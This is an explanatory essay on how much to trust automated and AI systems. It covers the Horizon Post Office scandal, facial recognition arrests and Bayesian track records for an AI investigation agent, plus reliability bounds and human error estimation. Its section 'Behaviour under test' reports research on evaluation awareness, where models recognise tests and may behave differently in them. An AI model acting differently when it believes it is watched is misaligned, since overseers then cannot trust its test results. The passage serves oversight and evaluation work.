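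AI advice can improve accuracy on average and still cause new mistakes. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants gave an answer, read an AI's analysis and could then revise their answer. Their accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 per cent, but all but one of the models also led a non-trivial number of people to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Some said they deferred to the analysis because it seemed expert, while others changed their minds after the AI drew attention to one striking detail. A company that measured only average accuracy would see the improvement and miss these errors.

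Doctors may also fail to benefit from seeing a model's reasoning. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that when a model gave a biased response, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect. Physicians tended to rate the biased responses poorly, so they may have sensed a problem they couldn't correct. The evidence is weak because an answer may have stayed wrong for reasons unrelated to the AI, and the estimated effect could be anywhere from about six to several thousand.

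### The Post Office and Horizon

All these people could have checked the machine, and most would have lost little by doing so. In the British Post Office scandal, the Post Office relied on a computer system and could make other people bear the consequences of the system's errors.

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches. Fujitsu's British subsidiary had built the accounting system, and subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, used it to record each sale and payment. If Horizon showed more cash than the branch held, the Post Office usually required the subpostmaster to make up the difference. Many paid with savings or loans. The Post Office could also bring prosecutions, as any private body in England and Wales can, and it prosecuted people it accused of theft, fraud or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900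 people in cases linked to Horizon, about 700 of them in prosecutions brought by the Post Office itself.

Horizon could create a shortfall in several ways. One fault was later named after the Scottish village of Dalmellington. A subpostmaster tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash, and the screen froze. She pressed the button several more times, and Horizon recorded a new delivery each time, leaving her £24,000 short on paper. Fujitsu then found more than 100 occurrences of the fault over about five years. Its support staff kept a log of known errors, but subpostmasters could not see it.

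Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, called the helpline dozens of times in 2004 as unexplained losses built up. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He could not afford a lawyer and had no access to the evidence that might have shown a fault in Horizon. The judge ruled against him in 2007, and a costs order of £321,000 bankrupted him.

In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a fault that had made the accounts of about 60 branches differ from the Post Office's central records. In their notes, they warned that news of it could affect court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing Horizon's figures. That autumn, the Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, for stealing £74,000. The prosecution did not tell her lawyers about the fault. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

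The Post Office often defended Horizon by pointing to the huge number of transactions it processed correctly. But that number is weak evidence against a subpostmaster whose account did not balance. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts each month, and Horizon creates a serious false shortfall in one account in 10,000. It will be right 99.99 per cent of the time but still produce about 14 false shortfalls a year. If another 14 subpostmasters a year cause serious shortfalls by stealing, an investigator who assumes that Horizon is right will accuse all 28, half of whom are innocent.

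Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led 555 claimants in a High Court case against the Post Office. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that early versions of Horizon were not remotely robust and that faults in the system could cause shortfalls. He compared the Post Office's defence of it to insisting that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned most of the rest at once. In July 2025, a public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams found that Post Office staff had known, or should have known, that the early system could make errors, but that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Williams also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

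### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone who used a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended removing this rule because it was burdensome and did little to detect real faults. The repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

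Courts then fell back on an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. This may be reasonable for a clock or a speedometer, because its faults are usually obvious or easy to test. But a large program can work correctly for thousands of users and fail for one who presses a key at the wrong moment. A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs containing the evidence that subpostmasters needed. The subpostmasters' lawyers had to know enough about a fault to ask for the right records.

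*Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021), by the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues, instead proposes that the party relying on a computer record should first disclose the system's known faults and how its owner manages them. If that left real doubt, the same party would have to prove that the record was reliable. Almost every criminal case now involves computer records, and the main objection is that a full inquiry into every text message would bring the courts to a halt.

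In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reforming the presumption. It suggested treating records generated by specialised software like Horizon differently from ordinary digital material such as text messages and photographs. The call closed that April and did not itself change the law.

An AI's findings would be hard to classify under this distinction, because an analysis agent may read ordinary logs and then generate an account of who did what. The account might be wrong even if the logs are correct, so a court that tested only the logs would miss the error.

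### When police treat a lead as an identification

Horizon's users were told that its figures were correct, but police departments that use facial recognition often have written warnings that it may be wrong. The software compares a face in a photo or video with a database of known people and returns the people who look most similar. A detective is then supposed to find separate evidence that one of them was involved.

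In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his wife and daughters, for stealing watches from a shop. The Michigan State Police had run a blurry image of the thief through face recognition software and picked out Williams's old driving-licence photograph, which was only the ninth-best match. In their report, they described the match as an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest. Detectives then showed six photographs to a security contractor who had seen the theft only in the video the image came from. She chose Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

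The contractor's choice added very little evidence, though it looked like confirmation. The software searches for people who resemble the thief and will usually find one, and the same resemblance may mislead a person comparing photographs. Suppose a database contains 5 million people and one in 100,000 looks enough like the thief to fool both the software and a witness. There will be about 50 such people, at most one of whom is guilty. Checking where Williams was on the day of the theft would have been a better test, because the answer did not depend on his appearance.

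Detroit police also arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023 after a facial recognition match and a photo line-up, although she was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match without independent evidence against them. Nobody knows how many of these arrests were wrong, because a department that finds no better suspect may never learn of its mistake. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a match alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

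### How organisations get used to failure

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers one explanation of why organisations accept warnings like these without acting on them. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 despite years of problems with the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Hot gas escaped through a seal soon after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

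NASA's engineers had first found gas damage to a seal in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They studied it, concluded that there was a margin of safety, and flew again. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with damage that had already proved survivable. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people repeatedly see an anomaly cause no harm and come to treat it as normal. She argues that the engineers were mostly following NASA's procedures, so a search for rule-breakers would miss the cause.

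The shuttle's earlier successes were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. *Challenger*'s last flight was the programme's 25th. Even if one launch in ten were fatal, there would have been about an 8 per cent chance of getting through the first 24 safely. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather might stiffen the seals. The burden of proof was on them, as it is on doubters under the legal presumption about computers, and they could not prove that the launch would fail.

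Vaughan's account fits part of the Horizon story. Fujitsu's staff dealt with faults one at a time, and the Post Office could often correct the affected accounts, so each repair could look like proof that the system was under control. But Horizon's anomalies did serious harm. They seemed harmless to the Post Office because it recorded many of the losses as theft or carelessness by subpostmasters instead of counting them as evidence against Horizon. Normalisation also does not explain why people who knew about a fault failed to disclose it to a defendant.

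This explanation fits facial recognition less well, because investigators didn't gradually accept a long series of known errors. The stronger explanation is that they rarely discovered their errors. AI investigations could follow either pattern. An engineer who corrects an agent's familiar mistake every week, without any harm, may come to regard it as a quirk. Another may never see the agent's mistakes and conclude that it doesn't make any.

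### Who is most certain

Donald MacKenzie, another sociologist, asked who believes most strongly in a technology. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems, he interviewed many of the systems' designers. The designers knew how much their accuracy figures depended on assumptions and on tests that differed from a real war. People who were committed to the missiles but had not built the guidance systems tended to be more confident. Opponents, including those who favoured bombers, were sceptical. MacKenzie calls this pattern the certainty trough, because on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, committed users are at the low point.

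The Horizon case broadly matches this pattern. Fujitsu's support staff recorded the faults, Post Office managers and lawyers insisted the system was reliable, and subpostmasters who had lost money doubted it. In Detroit, the state police who ran the search labelled the result a lead, but the detectives who received it treated it as an identification.

But people close to a system may not disclose their doubts about it. A senior Fujitsu engineer who knew about faults in Horizon did not disclose them when giving evidence for the prosecution, and a barrister warned the Post Office about this in 2013. Many makers of AI also sell it, which gives them a reason to sound confident. Palcuie's sceptical talk about Claude fits MacKenzie's pattern better than the claims of NeuBird's president do, though both men work for companies that make the systems they describe.

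People don't have to be certain that a system is reliable to over-rely on it, either. Skitka's participants thought the aid was less reliable than it was, and followed its wrong instructions anyway. MacKenzie's account is more useful for explaining how an organisation responds when someone reports an error. A manager who believes the system is sound will look for a mistake by the person who reported it, as the Post Office did for years.

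## How much should a failure lower trust?

People can react too strongly or too weakly to a machine's failure, but to judge their reaction we need to know how much the failure should have lowered their trust. Operators can use probability theory to estimate this if they have kept a track record, a count of the system's successes and failures on specified kinds of task.

### Updating an error rate

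Suppose an analysis agent has led 200 investigations and reached a wrong conclusion in four. Dividing four by 200 gives an estimated error rate of 2 per cent. This method works badly for short records, since an agent that had led only one investigation would get an estimate of either 0 or 100 per cent. Bayes' rule avoids the problem by starting from a prior, which describes what the operator believed before seeing any results. A uniform prior treats every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely.

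If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *k* errors in *n* investigations is proportional to *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Averaging all the possible values of *p*, with these chances as weights, gives

estimated error rate = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

This is the error rate after adding two imaginary investigations to the record, one right and one wrong. For four errors in 200, it is 5/202, or about 2.5 per cent. If the next investigation also goes wrong, it rises to 6/203, or about 3.0 per cent.

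The fifth error should therefore raise the operator's estimate by only half a percentage point. An operator who stopped using the agent over this error would be overreacting, unless 2.5 per cent was already close to the most she could accept. The same error should raise the estimate much more early on. After ten investigations, all correct, the estimate is 1/12, or 8.3 per cent, and an error in the eleventh raises it to 2/13, or 15.4 per cent.

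### Which cases went wrong

Now suppose all four errors occurred among 20 cases in which the logs were incomplete.

| Kind of case | Investigations | Wrong | Estimated error rate | After one more error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 4 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Incomplete logs | 20 | 4 | 23% | 26% |
| Complete logs | 180 | 0 | 0.5% | 1.1% |

The operator should now withdraw the agent's lead role in cases with incomplete logs and keep it for the rest. The agent does well on the nine cases in ten that have complete logs, so withdrawing the role everywhere would waste it. When logs are incomplete, almost a quarter of its conclusions are wrong, which is too many to let it keep the lead there. The table also shows that another error on a case with complete logs would double the estimated error rate for such cases, while an error on a case with incomplete logs would be no surprise.

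An operator who searches for patterns will find some by chance, so she should check how likely this one would be by chance. If the errors were unrelated to the logs, the chance that all four would fall among those 20 cases would be about 1 in 13,000. With only two errors, it would be about 1 in 105, and an operator who tried 50 unrelated ways of picking out 20 cases would find at least one that contained both errors about 38 per cent of the time. She should trust a pattern more if she had a reason to expect it. Here she did, because missing evidence is an obvious cause of wrong conclusions.

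### What a clean record shows

The agent made no errors in the 180 cases with complete logs, but its true error rate there is unlikely to be zero. To find out how high it could plausibly be, let the rate be *p* and assume that the cases are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in another. The chance of *n* correct conclusions in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

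(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 180 clean cases, it gives 1.7 per cent.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from the new keyhole operations, and advised using it when there were more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate much above 3 per cent, but not one of 2 per cent.

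The bound is a pessimistic limit, so it can mislead an operator who treats it as an estimate. Suppose a new agent has completed 30 investigations without an error, and an engineer has made six errors in 100. The agent's upper bound is 10 per cent and the engineer's estimated rate is 6.9 per cent, so the engineer may look safer. But this compares a near-worst case for the agent with an average for the engineer. The agent's rate, estimated the same way as the engineer's, is 1/32, or 3.1 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in this way, and adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism.

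The rule can also underestimate the possible failure rate, because cases are often not independent. If the 200 investigations came from 20 outages that each set off ten similar alarms, the agent may have faced only about 20 separate problems. A record with no failures would then give an upper bound nearer to 15 per cent than to 1.5 per cent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applied this criticism to a safety system for a nuclear power plant. It found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, since software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of tests.

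### One failure in a billion hours

An operator can show that an agent's error rate is below 1 per cent with about 300 independent cases without an error. Some systems must be far more reliable. Civil aircraft, for example, are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure.

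By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure to support that claim, or about 340,000 years with one copy of the system. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made a similar calculation in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. That system would fail about once in ten billion hours, so even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

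Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean test says about the future. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that a system will run for a further *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

A thousand hours without a failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, but only about one chance in 1,000 of another million. Someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and concludes that it will probably last a million must have believed something close to that before the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer has to start with a 46 per cent belief that the system will last a million hours for the test to raise that belief to 50 per cent.

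Finding and repairing faults during the test brings smaller and slower improvements over time. The faults that cause the most failures usually show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it helps less. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli projected the same trend for an experimental program and calculated that finding its 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

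Another idea is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. Three mediocre programs could make a highly reliable system this way if they failed independently. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are hard for everyone. This is a form of common-cause failure, and an operator who has one AI check another's investigation faces it too.

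Testing has become much cheaper since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini return to the question and accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. The main doubts are then whether the simulation resembles real use and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also say they did not set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Some engineers reply that putting probabilities on design faults is self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini answer that those engineers still have to argue that their preferred methods make accidents less frequent, which is also a claim about probability.

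*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) offers a justification for putting a new type of aircraft into service when it may have made only about 1,000 test flights and may eventually make a hundred million or more. The first approval needs to cover only a small fleet for perhaps six months, and safe flights in that period help to justify the next six months with more aircraft. This works only if engineers already have good reason to think that the software may contain no serious faults, usually from the way they designed and checked it. Engineers start with much less evidence of that kind for a language model, because nobody writes its behaviour line by line.

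### When one failure should change everything

A fifth error in 201 investigations mattered little because nobody believed the agent was nearly perfect. A failure matters much more when the case for using a system depends on the claim that it almost never fails.

Strigini (2025) gives a simple calculation. Engineers have concluded that a system fails once in ten million missions, and they are 90 per cent sure of their analysis. If they are wrong, it may fail once in 100. The average chance of failure is then

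0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

or about one in 1,000. Nearly all of this comes from the 10 per cent doubt about the analysis. The doubt is realistic: Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as reminders that safety assessments made before a system operates can be wrong.

Safe operation gradually removes the doubt. After 500 missions without a failure, the average chance of failure in Strigini's example falls to about seven in a million. But if mission 501 fails, it jumps to about one in 100, because a failure is 100,000 times more likely if the engineers were wrong than if they were right. The 500 good missions make almost no difference to this new estimate. People who lose most of their trust in a supposedly near-perfect machine after one failure may therefore be reasoning correctly.

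In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied how much good performance it should take to restore confidence, using a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car needs to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening without need or by missing a danger. They used conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only a few beliefs that she can defend, then takes the result from the least favourable prior that fits them.

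In their example, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who considers the type of failure needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain 95 per cent confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who ignores it. In another version, the assessor can't rule out that a sound monitor would never make this kind of error. The failure could then be proof that the monitor is unsound, so no number of correct decisions is enough to regain that confidence.

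The numbers are huge because the target is extremely demanding, and an operator judging an ordinary AI investigator will not need them. But the comparison shows why she should record more than whether the agent was right or wrong. Blaming a healthy server and inventing a log entry each count as one error, but the operator may have had good reason to think that an agent would never invent a log entry.

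### The cost of an error

An operator deciding where an AI should lead also needs to know the expected loss, which is the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause.

Accounting for the time lost to each error can reverse the earlier advice. Suppose a wrong conclusion from incomplete logs wastes two hours on a repair that doesn't work. At an error rate of 23 per cent, the expected loss is about 27 minutes per case. Suppose also that the cases with complete logs are break-ins, where missing a stolen password would lead to 1,000 hours of extra work. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the expected loss is about five and a half hours per case. The agent is about 40 times less likely to be wrong about a break-in, but its expected loss is 12 times as high. If an engineer would take an extra hour on either kind of case and make very few errors, the operator should let the agent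 lead the cases with incomplete logs and give the break-ins to the engineer.

The 0.5 per cent is the weak point in this calculation. The agent has not yet made an error in those cases, so the estimate of 1/182 depends heavily on the uniform prior. Another standard prior, also meant to assume very little, adds half an error and half a success to the record instead of one of each. It gives 0.5/181, or about 0.3 per cent, and cuts the expected loss to less than three hours. If the engineer's extra work took four hours, the two priors would lead to opposite decisions.

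*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* discusses this difficulty and warns that using a 95 per cent upper bound to be safe can backfire when it enters a decision. It recommends using whatever is actually known. For instance, an operator might know how often similar agents miss stolen passwords, which is a better starting point than a prior chosen for its neutrality.

An error's consequences matter when the operator decides what to do, but they should not affect which errors she counts. If a colleague happens to catch a wrong diagnosis before anyone acts on it, the agent was still wrong, and the next such diagnosis may go unnoticed.

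### A new model version

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but AI companies replace their models every few months. An operator with a record of 200 investigations by one version then has to decide how much that record applies to the next.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied software that an assessor believes, but does not know, to be at least as good as the software it replaces. If the old version's failure rate is *p* and the assessor's confidence in the new one is *c*, the highest average failure rate consistent with those beliefs is

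1 − (1 − *p*)*c*.

With an old rate of 2.5 per cent and 90 per cent confidence, this comes to about 12 per cent. The result is so high because the assessor has not said how often the new version would fail if she is wrong, so the method assumes it would fail every time.

A little testing removes most of this pessimism. One correct investigation shows that the new version doesn't always fail, and after ten correct ones, the same worst-case method gives about 2.9 per cent. The old record therefore keeps much of its value if the operator has good reason to expect an improvement and tests the new version a few times. Without that reason, she should start a new record.

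After an upgrade, an operator should not simply add the new results to the old count. Littlewood and colleagues show that using beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new one is certainly better. One reason is that smaller faults are harder to detect. Suppose the old version was equally likely to be perfect or to fail 10 per cent of the time, and the upgrade would cut a 10 per cent failure rate to 1 per cent. After 50 clean tests of the new version, an operator who used the old prior would estimate a failure rate of 0.05 per cent. The correct estimate is about 0.4 per cent, because a system that fails 1 per cent of the time will often pass 50 tests in a row.

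A maker's reputation adds only modest support. Littlewood and Strigini applied the formula from the first example to development methods. If a company's last ten releases were all good enough and the operator knows nothing else, the chance that the next will be good enough is 11/12, so there is about an 8 per cent chance that it won't be.

### Different work

The agent can also stay the same while its work changes. If cases with incomplete logs rise from a tenth of its work to half, its overall error rate will go from below 3 per cent to almost 12, even though it is no worse at either kind of case. An operator who kept separate records for cases with complete and incomplete logs can calculate this rise in advance, and all of her old records still apply.

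Judging how much a failure should lower trust is harder when the new cases differ in ways that nobody has measured. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticise the usual practice of keeping or discarding the whole record. In their example, a self-driving car has driven safely in a city in winter and is about to drive there in summer. Difficult situations make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, so the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous.

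Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for about as much as 120 summer ones. If the assessor already has 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the first 1,000 winter ones raise her confidence in the safety target from 84 to 90 per cent. Further winter driving adds little, because it cannot show whether summer is different. The ratio of roughly eight to one is specific to this example, and it depends on the new conditions looking easier than the old ones. An operator who moves an agent from routine outages to break-ins has no reason to expect easier conditions, so she can count very little of the old record.

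### Errors that nobody found

A track record contains only the errors that someone noticed. If reviewers catch half of an agent's wrong conclusions, four known errors in 200 conclusions probably mean about eight actual errors, which raises the estimated error rate from 2.5 to 4.5 per cent. If reviewers checked only 50 of the 200 conclusions and found four errors, the estimate is 5/52, or almost 10 per cent. The operator should leave out the other 150 rather than count them as successes, because nobody knows whether they were right.

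A good outcome may be weak evidence that the system was right. Salako and Muhammad note that when a car brakes and nothing bad happens, this doesn't show that it needed to brake. To judge the decision, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked. Similarly, when a restart ends an outage, it's still uncertain whether restarting was the right decision. An old track record still counts only for the cases in which someone established the right answer by other means.

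### Repairs that cause new faults

Engineers usually try to repair a system after an error, but the repair alone does not justify removing the error from the record. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. They cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where a repair is as likely to make the software worse as better. In their view, the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the system for a long time afterwards without a failure that the repair caused.

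Confirming that a repair worked takes far fewer cases than confirming that it did no damage. Suppose an agent was wrong in one in five cases with incomplete logs, and engineers add an instruction for handling them. If the instruction made no difference, the agent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of getting the next 14 such cases right, so 14 correct conclusions in a row are good evidence that it helped. But the instruction might also have made the agent too cautious, or careless about something else, in cases it used to handle well. Showing that any new fault affects fewer than 1 per cent of those cases would take about 300 investigations without an error.

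A careful operator will therefore keep the old errors in the record until the repaired agent has passed enough cases of the same kind. For other kinds of cases, she should treat the repaired agent as a new version that is probably, but not certainly, as good as the old one. The old successes count for more if the change was small and the repaired part interacts little with the rest of the system. Engineers can sometimes isolate the repaired part in conventional software, but they usually can't in a language model, because an added instruction becomes part of the text that the model reads in every case.

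### Behaviour under test

A language model can sometimes tell whether it is being tested or is in real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues studied it in 2025, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures it, explains how it can distort a test in either direction. A model might behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

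Recent studies find that many models can tell tests from real use, but that the effects of this ability vary. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. In every one, a simple statistical classifier could use the model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models represent the difference internally, but not that they act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, reports that a model's ability to detect a test can differ substantially from its tendency to behave differently in one. An operator therefore can't assume that a model is deceiving her because it recognises a test, or that its test results are sound because it has never mentioned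 being tested.

Littlewood and colleagues' formula for a new version can express this doubt, although they did not design it for this. The operator can treat the model under test and the model at work as two systems. If the model is wrong in 1 per cent of tests, and she is 95 per cent confident that it does at least as well in real use, its worst-case average error rate in real use is about 6 per cent. More tests of the same kind cannot bring this below 5 per cent, even if the model passes them all, because they don't measure how it behaves when it isn't being tested.

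Results from real investigations don't have this weakness if someone checked the conclusions and the agent couldn't tell which ones they would check. An operator can make the checks harder to predict by choosing the cases at random after the agent has finished.

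## How do engineers compare human error with machine error?

An operator who keeps a record of an AI's performance can estimate how often it is wrong. To decide whether an engineer would do better, she also needs the engineer's error rate, which she may not have. For rare and dangerous tasks, nobody has a record of human errors because there are too few real cases to estimate a rate from. Most reactor crews, for example, will never face a serious accident. Safety engineers therefore developed human reliability analysis, a group of methods for estimating how often people err at a defined task. They use different methods for machines, and neither set of methods fits language models well.

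### Breaking a task into steps

The most widely used method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain developed. He and Henry Guttmann described it in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983).

*Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) describes a method for estimating the probability of human error in a task. An analyst breaks the task into steps and looks up a basic error probability for each one in a handbook. She adjusts these probabilities for conditions in the plant, such as stress or badly designed equipment, and for the effect that an error in one step has on the next. She then draws a tree that branches into success and failure at each step, and adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure.

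Suppose a task has four steps, each with an error probability of 0.003, and any error spoils the task. The chance of failure is 1 − 0.997⁴, or about 1.2 per cent. If a later check catches nine errors in ten, the chance of failure falls to about 0.12 per cent. THERP gives a lot of weight to this kind of recovery.

A full THERP analysis can take a team of specialists a long time. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, or HEART, which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985, is much quicker because the analyst treats the task as a whole. She picks the closest of nine general types of task, each with its own basic error probability. She then chooses from a list of 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and she judges what share of its full effect applies. The formula is

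error probability = basic probability × product of [(multiplier − 1) × share + 1].

Suppose an engineer has to undo a configuration change during an outage by following written instructions. *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021) reprints the tables needed to calculate the probability of an error. The closest task type, restoring a system by following procedures with some checking, has a basic error probability of 0.003. The multipliers below come from the tables, and the shares are invented.

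| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Share that applies | Resulting factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time to detect and correct errors | 11 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Poor feedback from the system | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The three factors multiply to 17.5, so the estimated error probability is 0.003 × 17.5, or about 5 per cent. The tables give a range of 0.0008 to 0.007 for the basic probability, which puts the result between about 1.4 and 12 per cent.

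The calculation also helps a manager decide what to improve. Giving the engineer enough time would cut the estimate to about 1 per cent, while sending someone more experienced would cut it only to about 4 per cent.

HEART's weakness is that two reasonable analysts can get very different answers. An analyst would get about 3 per cent if they judged the time shortage to have only a fifth of its full effect. Another might classify the work as "a fairly simple task performed rapidly", which has a basic probability of 0.09. With the same three conditions, the formula gives 1.58, which is impossible for a probability. The second analyst has counted the hurry twice, once in the type of task and once as a condition. Aghaei and colleagues are particularly concerned about the share of the full effect assigned to each condition, because HEART gives analysts little concrete help in choosing it.

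### How good are the estimates?

The multipliers have held up fairly well. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, went through about 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 papers with usable data on errors. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, in some cases because they had found no new evidence either way. They raised the multiplier for severe emotional stress from 1.3 to 2, and the one for inconsistent displays and procedures from 1.2 to 3. They also added a multiplier for time of day, since people are about 2.4 times as likely to err at 3 a.m. as at 4 p.m. Williams was checking his own method, but many of the changes corrected his original figures.

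An estimate can be wrong even when its multipliers are sound. In 1997, Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested THERP, HEART and a third method by comparing their estimates with known error rates. *Estimating the impact of label design*, a study of medication errors, reports that on average 72 per cent of the estimates were precise, and Bell and Holroyd add that no method did better than the others. But an estimate counted as precise if it was within a factor of ten of the true value. For a task with a true error rate of 5 per cent, any estimate from 0.5 to 50 per cent would have counted.

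*The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), by the US nuclear regulator (NRC) and its partners, was a harder test. Fourteen licensed crews dealt with simulated accidents at a research centre in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts, who had not seen the results, predicted how often the crews would fail.

In one accident, a steam generator tube burst, which lets radioactive water leak out of the reactor's cooling circuit. The crews had to identify the damaged generator and isolate it. All 14 crews succeeded when their instruments worked, but seven failed when some of the radiation readings that would have revealed the leak were missing.

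The analysts had detailed descriptions of every task, but their estimates for the same task still varied widely. Even with the highest and lowest estimates for each task removed, the rest typically differed by a factor of about 100 in the burst-tube accidents and about ten in the others. Many estimates for the hardest tasks were also far too low. One team, using a shortened version of THERP, put the chance of failure at 2.5 per cent for a task that every crew failed. The team had assumed that crews following their emergency procedures must have understood what was wrong. But crews had to keep interpreting the situation as they worked, and some were so absorbed in the procedure that they did not react to readings in front of them.

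No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low, so an operator can't correct them by doubling or halving them. There were also too few simulator results to test the estimates for easy tasks. If all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true failure rate could plausibly be from one in 10,000 to 13 in 100. As a group, however, the analysts mostly ranked the hardest burst-tube tasks in the right order.

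Suppose a company has counted its AI's errors and found a rate of 2 per cent, and a consultant has used HEART to estimate a rate of 5 per cent for its engineers. The engineers' true rate might well be 1 per cent or 20 per cent, so the comparison doesn't show which is better. Human reliability analysis is more useful for finding the conditions that cause most errors. For a close comparison, the company should give the engineers and the AI the same cases and count the errors of both.

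The methods are still changing. NRC staff have since collected data on human error from a large number of studies and operating records and arranged them in 27 tables, which they plan to update. Data from the 1980s remain useful because people change slowly, but a similar table for a language model might be out of date within months.

### Parts that wear out and designs that are wrong

To estimate how often machines fail, engineers first distinguish random hardware failures from systematic faults. A random hardware failure happens when, for example, a valve corrodes or a relay burns out. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will fail, but engineers who have watched thousands of valves can predict how many will fail in a year. A systematic fault is a mistake in the design, the software or the instructions. It is present in every copy and causes a failure whenever the right conditions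 arise. Software doesn't wear out, so all its faults are systematic.

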